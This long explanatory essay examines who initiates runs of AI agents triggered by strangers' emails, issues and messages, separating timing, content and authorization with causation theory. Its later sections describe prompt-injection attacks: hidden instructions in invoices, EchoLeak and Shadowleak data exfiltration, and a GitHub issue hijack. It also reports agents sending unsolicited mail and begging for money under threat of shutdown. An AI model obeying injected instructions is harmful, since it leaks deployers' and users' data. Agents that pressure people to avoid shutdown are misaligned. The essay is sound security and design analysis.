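# AI agents set off by strangers' messages, and whose actions result

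## How an incoming message starts an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions as well as writes text. Developers connect the model to tools, meaning functions that search a database, send an email, change a record or pay out money. The model reads a task, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it has nothing left to do. With many agents, someone still types a request and watches what comes back, as with a chatbot.

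Some agents start automatically when an email arrives, a customer files a support ticket, or somebody reports a bug in a code repository. The deployer is the person or organization that sets up the agent, gives it instructions and access, and can switch it off. The sender is whoever sends the message. An outside sender has no administrative authority over the agent and may be a stranger to the deployer.

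It is hard to tell how common these agents are in late 2026. Microsoft's security researchers write that organizations are adopting agents rapidly and report that they keep finding badly configured ones in real workplaces, but they give no figures for either. The capability is now an ordinary office product. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Invoke agents as workflow steps with the agent node* (2026) marks a feature that places an agent inside an automated workflow as launched.

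For example, a small shop might have one support mailbox, with an agent set up to handle its messages. The agent can look up orders, answer customers and issue refunds through a tool that rejects amounts over 50 dollars. One night, while the owner is asleep, a customer writes that a teapot arrived cracked and asks for the 32 dollars back.

### From message to refund

The first step is the email's arrival. Anyone who knows a public support address can send mail to it without permission, and the shop's mail provider stores the teapot email just as it would store an advertisement.

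Next, news of the email has to reach the agent software. It travels through a connector, a piece of code that lets one service read from another and act in it. The event that the connector watches for, here a new email, is the trigger. Some connectors get a notice the moment something arrives, while others ask at intervals whether there is anything new. Microsoft's *Workflows*, a training lab for the company's agent-building product Copilot Studio, includes a trigger of the asking sort. It watches a to-do list on a schedule, so a run can take a few minutes to appear. (A run is one episode of agent activity, from the trigger to the last action it leads to.)

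Most triggers let the deployer narrow down what counts as an event. In the lab's order desk exercise, an email starts the workflow only if its subject line contains the words "Order Management". This filter keeps out newsletters and misdirected mail, but senders write their own subject lines, so anyone who knows the phrase can get past it. One of the lab's test emails, a fake prize notice with those words in its subject, starts a run. A model then sorts the message into one of four categories (quote requests, supplier delays, customer questions, everything else). The prize notice goes into the last category, and the workflow archives it. The scammer gains nothing, but the software has still read the message and acted on it.

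If a message gets past the sorting, the software gives the agent's model the deployer's standing instructions along with the payload, the text and data that arrive with the trigger. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the payload reaches the agent as a message, and the builder can add further directions to it, such as to summarize what has changed. At the shop, the model might get a paragraph from the owner about when to give refunds, followed by the customer's address, the subject line and the complaint about the teapot. But in the order-desk lab, the builder writes the agent's instructions for supplier delays with a gap in them, and at run time the software fills the gap with the body of the email, which puts a stranger's text in the middle of the instructions box.

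The best-known weakness of agents started by incoming messages is prompt injection, where the model wrongly follows instructions contained in the material it reads. This can happen because the model typically receives its own instructions and untrusted outside text together, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Microsoft's security researchers describe a setup much like the shop's, in which every email to an invoice mailbox starts a finance agent. The builder has told the agent to handle only invoices and simple finance questions. An outsider could still send what looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the company's files for something unrelated and email it back. The researchers propose a separate security check that can block each tool call before it happens. Their example fits poorly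 with the assurance in Microsoft's own documentation that "Agents only act based on their author's design and instructions." That is true of the list of tools, which the builder fixes in advance, but it is a much less reliable description of what the agent will do with them.

The model chooses which of those tools to use, in what order and with what values, but it cannot make up a new one. In the lab's supplier-delay exercise, a supplier emails that a shipment of e-readers will be late. The agent takes the product code from the email, looks up the stock in the warehouse system, finds none left, and creates a high-priority task for the people who reorder goods. The email did not include stock figures or ask for a task. At the shop, the model would look up the customer's order, find that a teapot was sent last week, and call the refund tool with the figure 32.

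The order database and the payment service both require a login, and nobody is there to log in. The agent therefore acts under stored credentials, which someone saved in advance to give it access.

Finally, the shop's agent writes to the customer that the money is on its way, and the run ends. Some deployers have a person review the reply before it goes out. When a customer question reaches the lab's order desk, the workflow drafts an answer, emails it to a reviewer and waits. If the reviewer approves, the workflow sends the answer; if not, it flags the original email for someone to handle by hand. When a customer asks for a price quote, the agent works it out and sends it without review. Another setting makes an agent that isn't confident enough to continue email the owner of the connection and wait for advice. Microsoft recommends this where "being wrong is more expensive than being slow".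 The shop's owner has turned on neither safeguard, and won't find out about the teapot until morning, if at all.

### Per message, by the clock, or on request

The shop's agent runs once for each message, at any hour. The lab's to-do trigger works on a schedule but has the same effect, because ordinary code checks for new items and the product then starts the agent once for each one. If there are no new items, the agent doesn't run.

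In a periodic check, a timer starts the model, which then looks at whatever has come in. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, has a periodic check called the heartbeat. By default it runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and the deployer can limit it to certain hours of the day. Each time, the model reads a short checklist, if the deployer has written one. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation begins with a quick look through the inboxes for anything urgent. When nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code word, which the software discards.

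Suppose the shop used a heartbeat on the hour and the half hour. An email that arrived at 9:05 would wait until 9:30, when one run would handle it along with everything else that had come in. On a quiet day the model would still run, at the owner's expense. How much this differs from a run per message depends partly on how the deployer sets up the agent. OpenClaw also has a command that triggers a heartbeat immediately, and a deployer who connected that command to a mailbox would again start the agent with every email.

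Some agents do nothing until somebody names them in a discussion or assigns them a job. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested one that helps fix bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code and people report faults by opening "issues". Outsiders can open an issue and comment on it, but the agent stays idle until a developer who maintains the code puts a special tag on the issue. The software then sends the agent the issue's text, all its comments and a copy of the code. The developer therefore starts the run, but most of what the agent reads may come from strangers.

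The assistant's own developers told the testers that a person who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues rejected this because the person tagging may not see everything in the issue that the model reads. It also matters who is allowed to mention the agent, because if anyone can start a run that way, the deployer effectively has an agent that runs on every message.

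### Whose login the agent uses

Whose permission a run uses is a separate question from who decides when it happens and what it is about. Permissions are unusually well documented for Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's business customers use to build their own agents. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent the maker or author. In a one-person business, the builder is also the deployer, while in a larger company the builder is typically an employee.

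In Copilot Studio, topic triggers respond to what a user types, while event triggers respond to events elsewhere: a new file in a cloud folder, a finished task, a changed database row, a new email, or the passing of a set interval. To test the agent before publication, the builder has to choose a recorded event and pass it to the agent manually. After publication, the agent reacts automatically each time the trigger fires.

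In a chat, an agent that lacks access to something can ask the user to sign in. A background run has no user to ask, as reshmee points out in *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a guide for builders. If the builder forgets this, the agent still sends a login request, gets no answer, and can't continue the session. Microsoft therefore tells builders to set up every action that needs a login with their own working credentials beforehand. The trigger also needs a login, and according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, only the builder's account can authorize it, so builders can only watch systems they already have access to.

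According to Microsoft's training material for builders, the agent does everything "as you". If the shop's owner used a personal login to connect the agent to the mailbox and the payment service, the answer about the teapot goes out from the owner's account, and the payment service cannot distinguish the agent's refund from one the owner gave.

Such a login can give a workflow access to a lot of data. For example, one kind of workflow step sends a question to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite. The step runs as whichever user the builder connected and can draw on that user's mail, files, calendar and chats, so Microsoft advises choosing the account carefully.

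Microsoft's security researchers include the use of builder credentials in a list of ten common misconfigurations, because everyone who uses the agent then gets the builder's permissions. For that reason, an agent's tools normally use the credentials of the person using the agent, and Microsoft warns builders who change this. But according to the documentation, an event trigger works only with the builder's credentials. Microsoft also warns builders about this before they publish, and advises them to keep the trigger narrow and test what information the payloads contain.

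A builder can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do with the login. Reshmee suggests treating it like a service account, an account for a piece of software, and giving it as few rights as possible. An agent that answers email needs to reply and send, so the builder can leave those two actions on and switch off the ones that list or open other mail. Similarly, the shop's tool caps refunds at 50 dollars, even though the owner's login could refund any amount.

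Microsoft rebuilt the product in the summer of 2026. In the new version, triggers belong to workflows instead of agents, and the builder adds the agent as a step in a workflow, according to *Copilot Studio's New Harness* in the newsletter powerplatstack. Older agents still work alongside the new ones, but there is no way to transfer them, according to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*. Moving the trigger did not by itself change whose account is used. In Microsoft's order-desk exercise, which uses the new workflows, every connection must run on the account of the person doing the exercise.

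Microsoft has been slow to deliver an alternative to builder credentials. D365Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, said that each user of a triggered agent could supply their own credentials from June 2, 2025. Later documentation still described the builder's credentials as the only choice. In 2026 Microsoft announced much the same feature again. A notice reposted by the IT firm itelio gave July 30 as the date for a public preview, while Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) put the preview in August and general release in January 2027.

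An "end user" here is a colleague who switches the agent on for their own work, so that it runs on that colleague's access instead of the builder's. The customer with the cracked teapot is not an end user and never logs in to anything. With the new option, the agent uses the stored credentials of a different person inside the organization, but the customer's message still sets off actions under someone else's name.

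Administrators are also getting more control. According to another notice on itelio's site, a setting that bars builder credentials from all of an agent's tools was scheduled for August 25, 2026, and is off by default. A company worried about data leaks or unwanted usage can follow Microsoft's *Data policy example* to stop its staff from adding event triggers at all. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists a preview feature, first announced in November 2025, that avoids using a person's login by giving each agent its own identity, to which administrators can attach permissions. In principle, a refund made under such an identity would appear in the records as the agent's rather than the owner's.

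## What it takes to initiate an action

The shop's owner can look up whose login a refund used, but has to reason out who started it, because both the owner, who was asleep, and the customer, who wrote an email about a teapot, had a part in it. As a first attempt, we can define the initiator of a run as the party whose act explains why the run happened when it did. This is nearly right, but it includes a few people who clearly initiated nothing.

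### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a book about animals and people, the philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to show how someone's reasons can explain what they do when nerve impulses already explain every movement of their muscles. He answered that a person who asks "why did that happen?" may be asking for either of two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off a process on a particular occasion. A structuring cause arranged things so that that kind of event would set off that process.

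*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates this with a garage door that suddenly opens on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This triggering explanation, however detailed, leaves out the odd part, which is that somebody connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that an open door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or did it as a joke. Dretske later used a computer as his own example in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

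Lockery and Stich doubted that Dretske's larger theory fits human thought, but the distinction doesn't depend on the theory. They also remark that a thermostat is not very interesting for Dretske's purposes because a person wired it, but this makes it a good comparison for the shop. The customer's email triggered the run that ended in a 32-dollar refund that night. The email could do this, instead of sitting unread until morning, because the owner had set up an agent to run when emails arrived.

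Who initiated the run is a separate question from who made the refund. Dretske counted a movement as an animal's own behavior if an important part of its cause lies inside the animal. A rat that presses a lever when a light comes on is behaving, while a rat whose paw an experimenter pushes down is not. By this standard the refund was the agent's behavior, even though the customer set it off, because it resulted from how the model read the complaint and which tool it chose.

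### Why the question is about "now"

The argument that the sender is the initiator has two premises. The first is that the initiator of an action is the party whose act explains why it happened when it did. The second is that the sender's act explains the timing and no act of the deployer does.

*Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) gives a reason to emphasize "now": many why-questions contain an unspoken comparison. Suppose a famine follows a drought in India, where the government had stored no food. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the lack of stores explains why it struck India and not countries that had them. Both answers are correct, and which one a person wants depends on the comparison they have in mind. To initiate something is to get it going, so the comparison with other times seems the natural one.

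The owner initiated the practice of automatic refunds by setting up the agent months ago. That doesn't mean the owner initiated the single refund run in dispute here, just as a government that introduces a state pension doesn't initiate each payment.

An act can explain the timing of an event without being a cause of it in any ordinary sense. Lipton discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a truck at an intersection. If he hadn't sped earlier, he would have reached the intersection at a different moment and missed the truck. Yet we wouldn't call the speeding a cause of the crash, which Lipton explains by saying that it made a crash of that sort no more likely. Similarly, a late train might have kept the customer from writing until 2 a.m., but the railroad did not initiate a refund. The customer's email made a refund much more likely, and an initiator's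 act has to do that as well as explain the timing.

A person can help bring about an action without initiating it. On August 18, 2026, Jay, the founder of a database product, commented on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, he reports that two AI agents found the comment, read the product's website, tracked down an email address and sent sales pitches. The comment made the emails more likely and helps explain their timing, but it would be perverse to say that Jay initiated sales pitches to himself. He was talking to the other people on the site, and as he writes, posting there "is not an invitation to use my inbox".

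The customer, by contrast, wrote to the shop, so the definition also needs to specify whom the act is directed at. The initiator of a run is the party whose act, directed at the agent or its deployer, made such a run more likely and explains why it happened when it did. An email to a support address or a bug report in a project's repository meets this definition, but a remark that an agent happens to find does not.

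### What the deployer's acts explain

The customer's email clearly explains the timing of the run, because without the email there would have been no run. The claim that no act of the deployer explains the timing needs closer examination.

Lipton's account of comparisons supports the claim up to a point. He argues that to explain why one thing happened and another didn't, we have to cite something in the history of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Suppose the refund happened on Tuesday night and nothing happened on Monday night. The owner's setup was the same both nights, so it can't explain the difference.

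A stranger's message explains when an agent acts only while the agent's setup stays the same. If a shop owner installed the agent in March, that decision explains why a customer's 2 a.m. email now leads to an immediate refund, when a year ago the customer would have waited until the shop opened. The owner also controls the delay between message and action. Having the agent check for messages periodically can add half an hour, and requiring human review can add a day.

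Sometimes the deployer acts last. An owner who switches the agent off for a week's vacation and then switches it back on with a full mailbox has decided when those runs happen. So has the developer who tags an issue for the GitHub agent that Eykholt and colleagues tested, even if strangers wrote everything in the issue. In both cases the deployer, or someone working for the deployer, is the initiator. The premise holds for an agent, like the shop's, that the deployer has left running unchanged with a trigger that fires on each message, but not for every agent that reads strangers' mail.

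### When a later act displaces an earlier one

If the customer initiated the run, does the owner's setup still count as a cause of the refund, or is it only a background condition?

A house fire needs many things, including oxygen, but we call the arsonist's act the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts rely on this everyday habit of selection. They also argued that a later human act can displace an earlier cause if it is free, deliberate and informed. In one of their examples, which Lipton quotes, A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken and starts a fire. The flames are about to die out when B, acting independently of A, deliberately pours gasoline on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré treat B's act, not A's, as the cause of the forest fire.

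The customer's email doesn't displace the owner's setup as a cause in this way. The customer wrote freely and deliberately but, unlike B, who could see the flames, didn't know that an agent would read the message, let alone that it could pay out money. An attacker who knows about the agent and writes a message to exploit it is much more like B. So, slightly surprisingly, the more innocent the sender is, the more firmly the deployer remains a cause of what happened.

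Hart and Honoré sometimes still treat the earlier party's conduct as a cause when a later party acts deliberately. According to Lipton, they make this exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit often. If you leave your car unlocked overnight in New York City and someone steals it, your carelessness is still a cause of the loss. Prompt injection is now so well known that a deployer who connects a public mailbox to a refund tool is in a similar position. Foresight also matters, so someone who lights a fire knowing from a reliable forecast that a hurricane is an hour away can't blame the hurricane for spreading it. The shop's owner not only foresaw emails from strangers but deployed the agent solely to answer them.

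Lipton thinks the exception should be wider. In a case Hart and Honoré discuss, someone carelessly leaves an elevator shaft open, and a boy posing as the operator invites a man to step in. On their account, the boy's act displaces the carelessness as the cause of the man's injury. Lipton replies that the open shaft was still a cause if it made the injury significantly more likely. It would not be a cause if the boy was determined to hurt someone and would almost certainly have found another way.

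Lipton's test seems better for agents, because people keep finding new ways to exploit them and a deployer could always argue that the latest method wasn't yet common. If a fraudster tricks the shop's agent into a refund, the setup made that loss more likely even if nobody had tried the trick before. But if the fraudster had already stolen the owner's payment password and was about to use it, the agent made little difference.

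Providing an opportunity for a result is not always enough to cause it. *Causes, Duties and Risks*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology law, describes a case in which a careless audit failed to reveal a company's true finances and the company went on trading at a loss. The Court of Appeal held that the audit gave the company the opportunity to lose money but did not cause the losses. The company itself decided to keep trading, whereas at the shop no person decided anything between the email and the refund, so the link between the setup and the result is more direct.

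All of this concerns how to explain an event, and blame may follow different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports two criticisms of Hart and Honoré's approach. One is that its tests are so vague that a court applying them is really deciding who should pay. The other is that a good test for explaining an event may be a bad test for assigning responsibility. The second criticism limits the argument about initiators. Even if the customer's email best explains why a run happened at 2 a.m., the owner may be responsible for it, just as employers are responsible for harm that their employees cause.

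### Doorbells, vending machines, tripwires and clerks

Older arrangements in which one person sets something up and another sets it off help to place the sender of a message.

A visitor who presses a doorbell initiates the ringing, even though the householder wired the bell years ago. The visitor knows the button rings the bell and presses it for that reason. But the householder still decides whether to open the door, whereas the shop's agent, in effect, opens it as well.

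A vending machine is more like the shop because it hands over goods while its owner sleeps. The buyer initiates each sale, knows they are dealing with a machine, and picks the item by number. The teapot customer couldn't select a refund that way. They asked for money by email, and the model could have offered a replacement or requested a photo of the crack instead. So the customer started the process but had much less control over the result than someone buying a can of soda.

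Suppose somebody strings a tripwire across a path and a walker sets off an alarm. The walker's step explains why the alarm went off at that moment, but the walker wasn't approaching anyone and didn't know the wire was there. On the definition above, the walker triggered the alarm without initiating it. The step also doesn't displace the act of the person who strung the wire, because it wasn't informed. A sender who has never heard of AI agents knows as little about the mechanism as the walker does, but the sender meant to approach the deployer and get a response.

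The hardest comparison is with a clerk. Suppose the owner employs a clerk to answer letters, with a general instruction to refund breakages up to 50 dollars. The customer's letter prompts the clerk to work on the case, but the clerk then makes a free, deliberate and informed decision. On Hart and Honoré's approach, we might well say that the clerk's decision caused the refund and that the letter merely gave the clerk a reason for it. If a model's choice were the same kind of decision, the customer would have initiated the run, but the agent would have initiated the refund.

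We don't need to settle here whether a model's choice can be free in that sense, which is a much larger question. There is a strong case that the sender initiated the run as a whole, but a weaker one that the sender initiated each action within it. The supplier with the late e-readers initiated a run at Microsoft's order desk, but it would be a stretch to say that the supplier initiated the restocking task, which the supplier never mentioned in the email.

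### A sender who doesn't know about the agent

The teapot customer probably expected a person to read the email in the morning. Did the customer really initiate the agent's run without knowing the agent existed?

A single act has many true descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who drives at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area and is also driving a Mercedes. Both describe the same drive, but only the speed is likely to matter if he injures someone. Similarly, the customer wrote to the shop, asked for 32 dollars and started an agent. All three describe the same act, but the customer meant to do only the first two and did not know that the message would start an agent.

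The fake prize notice in Microsoft's exercise is a more extreme case. A real scammer would probably send such a notice to thousands of addresses, hoping that a person would fall for it, without caring who. If it reached an order desk like the one in the exercise, the scammer would still have initiated the run that archived it, because the email would have been directed at that address, made a run more likely and explained the run's timing. Initiating a run doesn't require having it in mind, and the conclusion sounds odd only if we assume it does.

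### Forty messages at once

Suppose the shop uses a heartbeat like OpenClaw's, which runs the model every half hour, and at 9:30 the model finds forty new emails. Periodic checks like this make it even harder to say who initiated the run.

In this setup, the owner initiated the run by choosing the schedule. The model would have run at 9:30 even with an empty mailbox, so none of the forty senders caused the run or determined its timing. The teapot email explains one of the things the agent did during the run, because without that email the agent would still have run but would not have issued the teapot refund.

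The answer changes if ordinary software checks the mailbox at 9:30 and starts the model only when there is at least one new message. The usual legal test is whether the event would have happened "but for" a given act. Under this test, each of the forty senders can shift the blame to the others, because the other thirty-nine emails would have been enough to start the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same puzzle with two hunters who independently shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. The but-for test seems to imply that neither hunter caused his death.

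Hart and Honoré, along with the legal scholar Richard Wright, favored a test that avoids this result. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each hunter's shot is a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient set that leaves out the other shot. Likewise, each email together with the 9:30 check was sufficient to start the model. Each of the forty senders therefore partly initiated the run, and the schedule explains why it came on the half hour.

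Knowing that an agent reads strangers' email isn't enough to tell who initiated a run, because small changes to the software can change the answer. If the software waits until forty messages have built up, the fortieth sender's message determines when the run happens, even though that sender contributed no more than the other thirty-nine. If it starts a separate run for each message, as in Microsoft's to-do exercise, there are forty runs, each with its own initiator.

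### When the sender is an AI agent

Every sender so far has been a person, but a sender can now be an AI agent. In September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands sent large numbers of unsolicited emails. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) reports that people set up the agents, which then write to journalists, lawyers and academics to offer small paid services, such as checking the facts in an article for 20 dollars. The earnings can pay for the computing that keeps the agents running. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, estimated that he received about 40 of these emails in a week. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologized to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails."

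Suppose one of these agents emails the shop, offering a report on the teapot market, and the shop's agent sends a polite refusal. If Tang is right, no person triggered the exchange by telling the first agent to write, but people still gave the agents email access and a reason to look for money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes agents begging for 20 dollars and warning that they would otherwise be shut down. *iLands launches*, PawLogic's announcement of the platform, stresses that nobody scripted the agents' social behavior, such as giving up some of their own tokens to light virtual candles for an agent that had run out. Unscripted behavior can still be a predictable result of how people set up the agents and their environment.

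In other cases, a person is more directly involved. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn a wallet holding $4.75 into $10, under three rules about honesty and identity. The agent also wrote, "I set up my own mail server and am sending this myself." If that is accurate, whoever set the task caused the agent to be active that day, but didn't choose Schneier as a recipient or decide when to send the email.

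An agent's account of itself is weak evidence. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo discusses a pitch he received from an iLands agent and points out that the text can't show what instructions the agent followed or whether a person reviewed the pitch. He also examines another agent's email, which mentions a human who reviews publication decisions, and notes that this doesn't mean the human approved the email.

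The law offers a model for treating an agent as an initiator, even if an initiator has to be a "party". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law recognizes animals, vehicles and fires as causes of harm, but holds only people and organizations such as companies responsible for it. Similarly, we can say that the iLands agent initiated the shop's run and then ask separately which people should answer for the agent. To make that easier, Kgomo would like agents' messages to include a verifiable account of whose authority the agent is using and how to reach someone who can stop it.

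The alternative, insisting on a human initiator and tracing the chain back until we find one, has problems. The iLands agent's run had its own trigger, which might have been a person's request, a timer or an email from another agent. In the Hacker News case, the chain leads back to a comment by the person who received the emails. The nearest relevant human act may also be too old to explain why anything happened now.

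Jay expects that people will use agents to screen their mail, so a sales agent and an inbox agent could complete an exchange with no human present. Something similar may already be happening in customer support. In *We Do Not Build for Humans*, Khurana writes that AgentMail, which sells email services for agents, receives support emails from agents that signed up without a human directing them. AgentMail has an obvious interest in this story. But if a support agent answered those emails, people would be only structuring causes of the exchange.

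### What a "de facto" initiator is

We can call a sender the de facto initiator of a run when their message started it, whatever they knew or wanted. The shop's owner could check the logs to confirm that the customer's email started the run, which would not have happened without it. The owner has therefore let anyone who knows the support address determine when the agent runs.

Saying that the customer initiated the refund doesn't mean that the customer chose to have an agent handle the complaint, or had any authority over the owner's payment account. It also leaves open whose intention the refund carried out. The owner's decision to set up the agent is still part of the explanation, since the customer acted without knowing about the agent. If the agent had refunded the wrong order, the owner could truthfully say that "a customer initiated it", but this would explain little beyond the timing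 of the mistake.

A sender's position can change even if the messages stay the same. Suppose the money arrives two minutes after the customer's email, and the customer guesses that software runs the mailbox at night. A week later the customer writes again at 2 a.m., this time about a chipped saucer, because the software will answer and the owner won't. The two runs might look identical in the logs, but the customer started the second one knowingly and on purpose, as a visitor rings a doorbell, so the qualifier "de facto" is no longer needed.

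## Separating timing, content and authorization

The shop's owner can know that the customer started the refund run without knowing why the agent chose a refund or why the payment service accepted it. To find out, we have to ask separately who decided when the run happened (timing), who decided what it was about (content), and whose permission it used (authorization).

The initiator of a run determines its timing. The content usually consists of a task and some material to work on, which can come from different people. The shop's owner told the agent to deal with complaints, and the customer supplied the complaint, including the figure of 32 dollars. Authorization comes from the person whose access rights the agent's tools relied on, in this case the owner.

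Timing, content and authorization can each change while the other two stay the same. With a half-hourly check like OpenClaw's, the schedule determines when the shop's agent runs, but the customer still writes the complaint and the agent still uses the owner's login to issue the refund.

Suppose the owner replaces the mailbox with a button on the shop's website, and each press makes the agent check the stock and update the "sold out" notices. Customers still decide when the agent runs, and it still uses the owner's login, but the owner alone decides what it does. If the owner instead keeps the mailbox but limits the agent to what each customer's own account allows, such as returning something that customer bought, the customer still controls timing and content. The agent now acts with the customer's permissions instead of the owner's.

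| Arrangement | Timing | Content | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks an assistant to summarize their inbox | The user | The user's task, other people's emails | The user |
| A stranger's issue starts automatic triage (sorting and labeling) | The stranger | The deployer's task, the stranger's text | The deployer |
| A ping with no content starts a fixed task | Whoever sends the ping | The deployer | The deployer |
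| A maintainer labels a stranger's issue to start work on it | The maintainer | Mostly the stranger, though the maintainer picked the issue | The maintainer, for the project |
| A logged-in customer cancels their own order | The customer | The customer | The customer, through their own account |
| A daily digest summarizes strangers' mail | The deployer, through a schedule | The deployer's task, strangers' text | The deployer |
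| An accountant's agent files a client's standard tax form on the due date, using the client's login | The accountant | The accountant | The client |

In the inbox summary, other people wrote nearly everything the model reads, even though the task seems to involve only the user and the assistant. The daily digest is much the same, except that a timer starts it rather than a request from the user.

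Automatic triage lets a stranger control the timing and much of the content of a run that uses someone else's permission. The potential harm depends on how broad that permission is. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes a flaw, since fixed by Anthropic, that could have let a stranger's issue lead to full write access to a repository.

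Someone who sends a ping contributes no words, but can still affect the result by choosing when to send it. If the agent's fixed task is to publish the latest draft of a web page, and the ping arrives while the draft is half finished, the agent will publish an unfinished page. Timing, content and authorization are still separate questions, and answering one never settles another, but a person who controls the timing can sometimes influence the content.

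### An email that waits for a question

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, shows how much a stranger could do through content alone. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at the security firm Aim found the attack.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software first searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and gives what it finds to the model along with the question. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email people who do. In Aim's demonstration, an outsider's email sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked about something it seemed relevant to. The software then retrieved the email, and the model followed the instructions in it. The model took sensitive information from the other material it had been given and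 put it in a web address. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack, because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, likewise describes the theft as occurring "with no user interaction". Both descriptions are reasonable, since staff can't protect themselves by being careful about what they click. But they leave out the employee's question, without which the email wouldn't have been retrieved. The attacker could make retrieval more likely by covering many subjects in the email, but couldn't choose when it happened.

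The employee therefore started the run. The attacker's email didn't make the run more likely, because the employee would have asked the question anyway. The employee also supplied the task, and Copilot searched with the employee's access. The attacker supplied only some of the material Copilot read, but that was enough to change what the run did.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

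The same paper describes a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions led the agent to look for sensitive data in the inbox and send it to an outside address. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The data was sent from the AI service instead of the user's computer, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Anyone investigating who had influenced the run would need the service's own logs.

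### The confused deputy

Ravia compares Copilot's model to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's access rights no matter who starts it. Such programs caused trouble long before language models. The best-known account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short, "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anything there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission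 to write to that directory, and this destroyed the billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, and Tymshare had never wanted the compiler to change it. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". It was supposed to use Tymshare's permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging information, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which permission it was using. He called the compiler a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority but is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

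The customer decided when the compiler ran and which file it wrote to, while Tymshare's permission let it write there. GNU, the free software project, says that separating designation from authorization can produce a confused deputy. Designation means saying which thing to act on, so it is part of what we have been calling content.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name, but none of the obvious checks worked. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Tymshare then let the compiler specify which of its two permissions it was using, but some programs needed more than two.

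Hardy preferred capabilities, a kind of digital key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a key to the output file instead of its name, so a customer without a key to the billing file couldn't ask the compiler to write there. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that makes code-checking tools, recommends capabilities for AI agents too, arguing that agents will produce huge numbers of confused deputies.

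An agent is harder to fix than a compiler. Tymshare's programmers could find each place in the code where the compiler wrote to a file and specify whose permission it should use. In a language model, no line of code marks where it stops acting on the deployer's instructions and starts acting on the sender's text.

But an agent that uses the deployer's authority to carry out a stranger's request isn't always a confused deputy. The teapot customer had no access to the shop's payment account, but the owner intended refunds to go to people with cracked teapots. Businesses give employees authority to use for customers. The deputy is confused only when it uses that authority in a way that the person asking had no right to allow and the person who granted it didn't intend. If a fraudster with no order talks the agent into a refund, the agent is a confused deputy, even though the run has the same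 entries as the teapot customer's in all three columns of the table.

### The label at 10:01 and the label at 10:03

In EchoLeak, nobody at the company had approved the outsider's email for the model to read. A flaw that the security company CodeAnt AI found in August 2026 is more complicated, because the software tried to limit what the model would read but based that limit on the wrong person's action.

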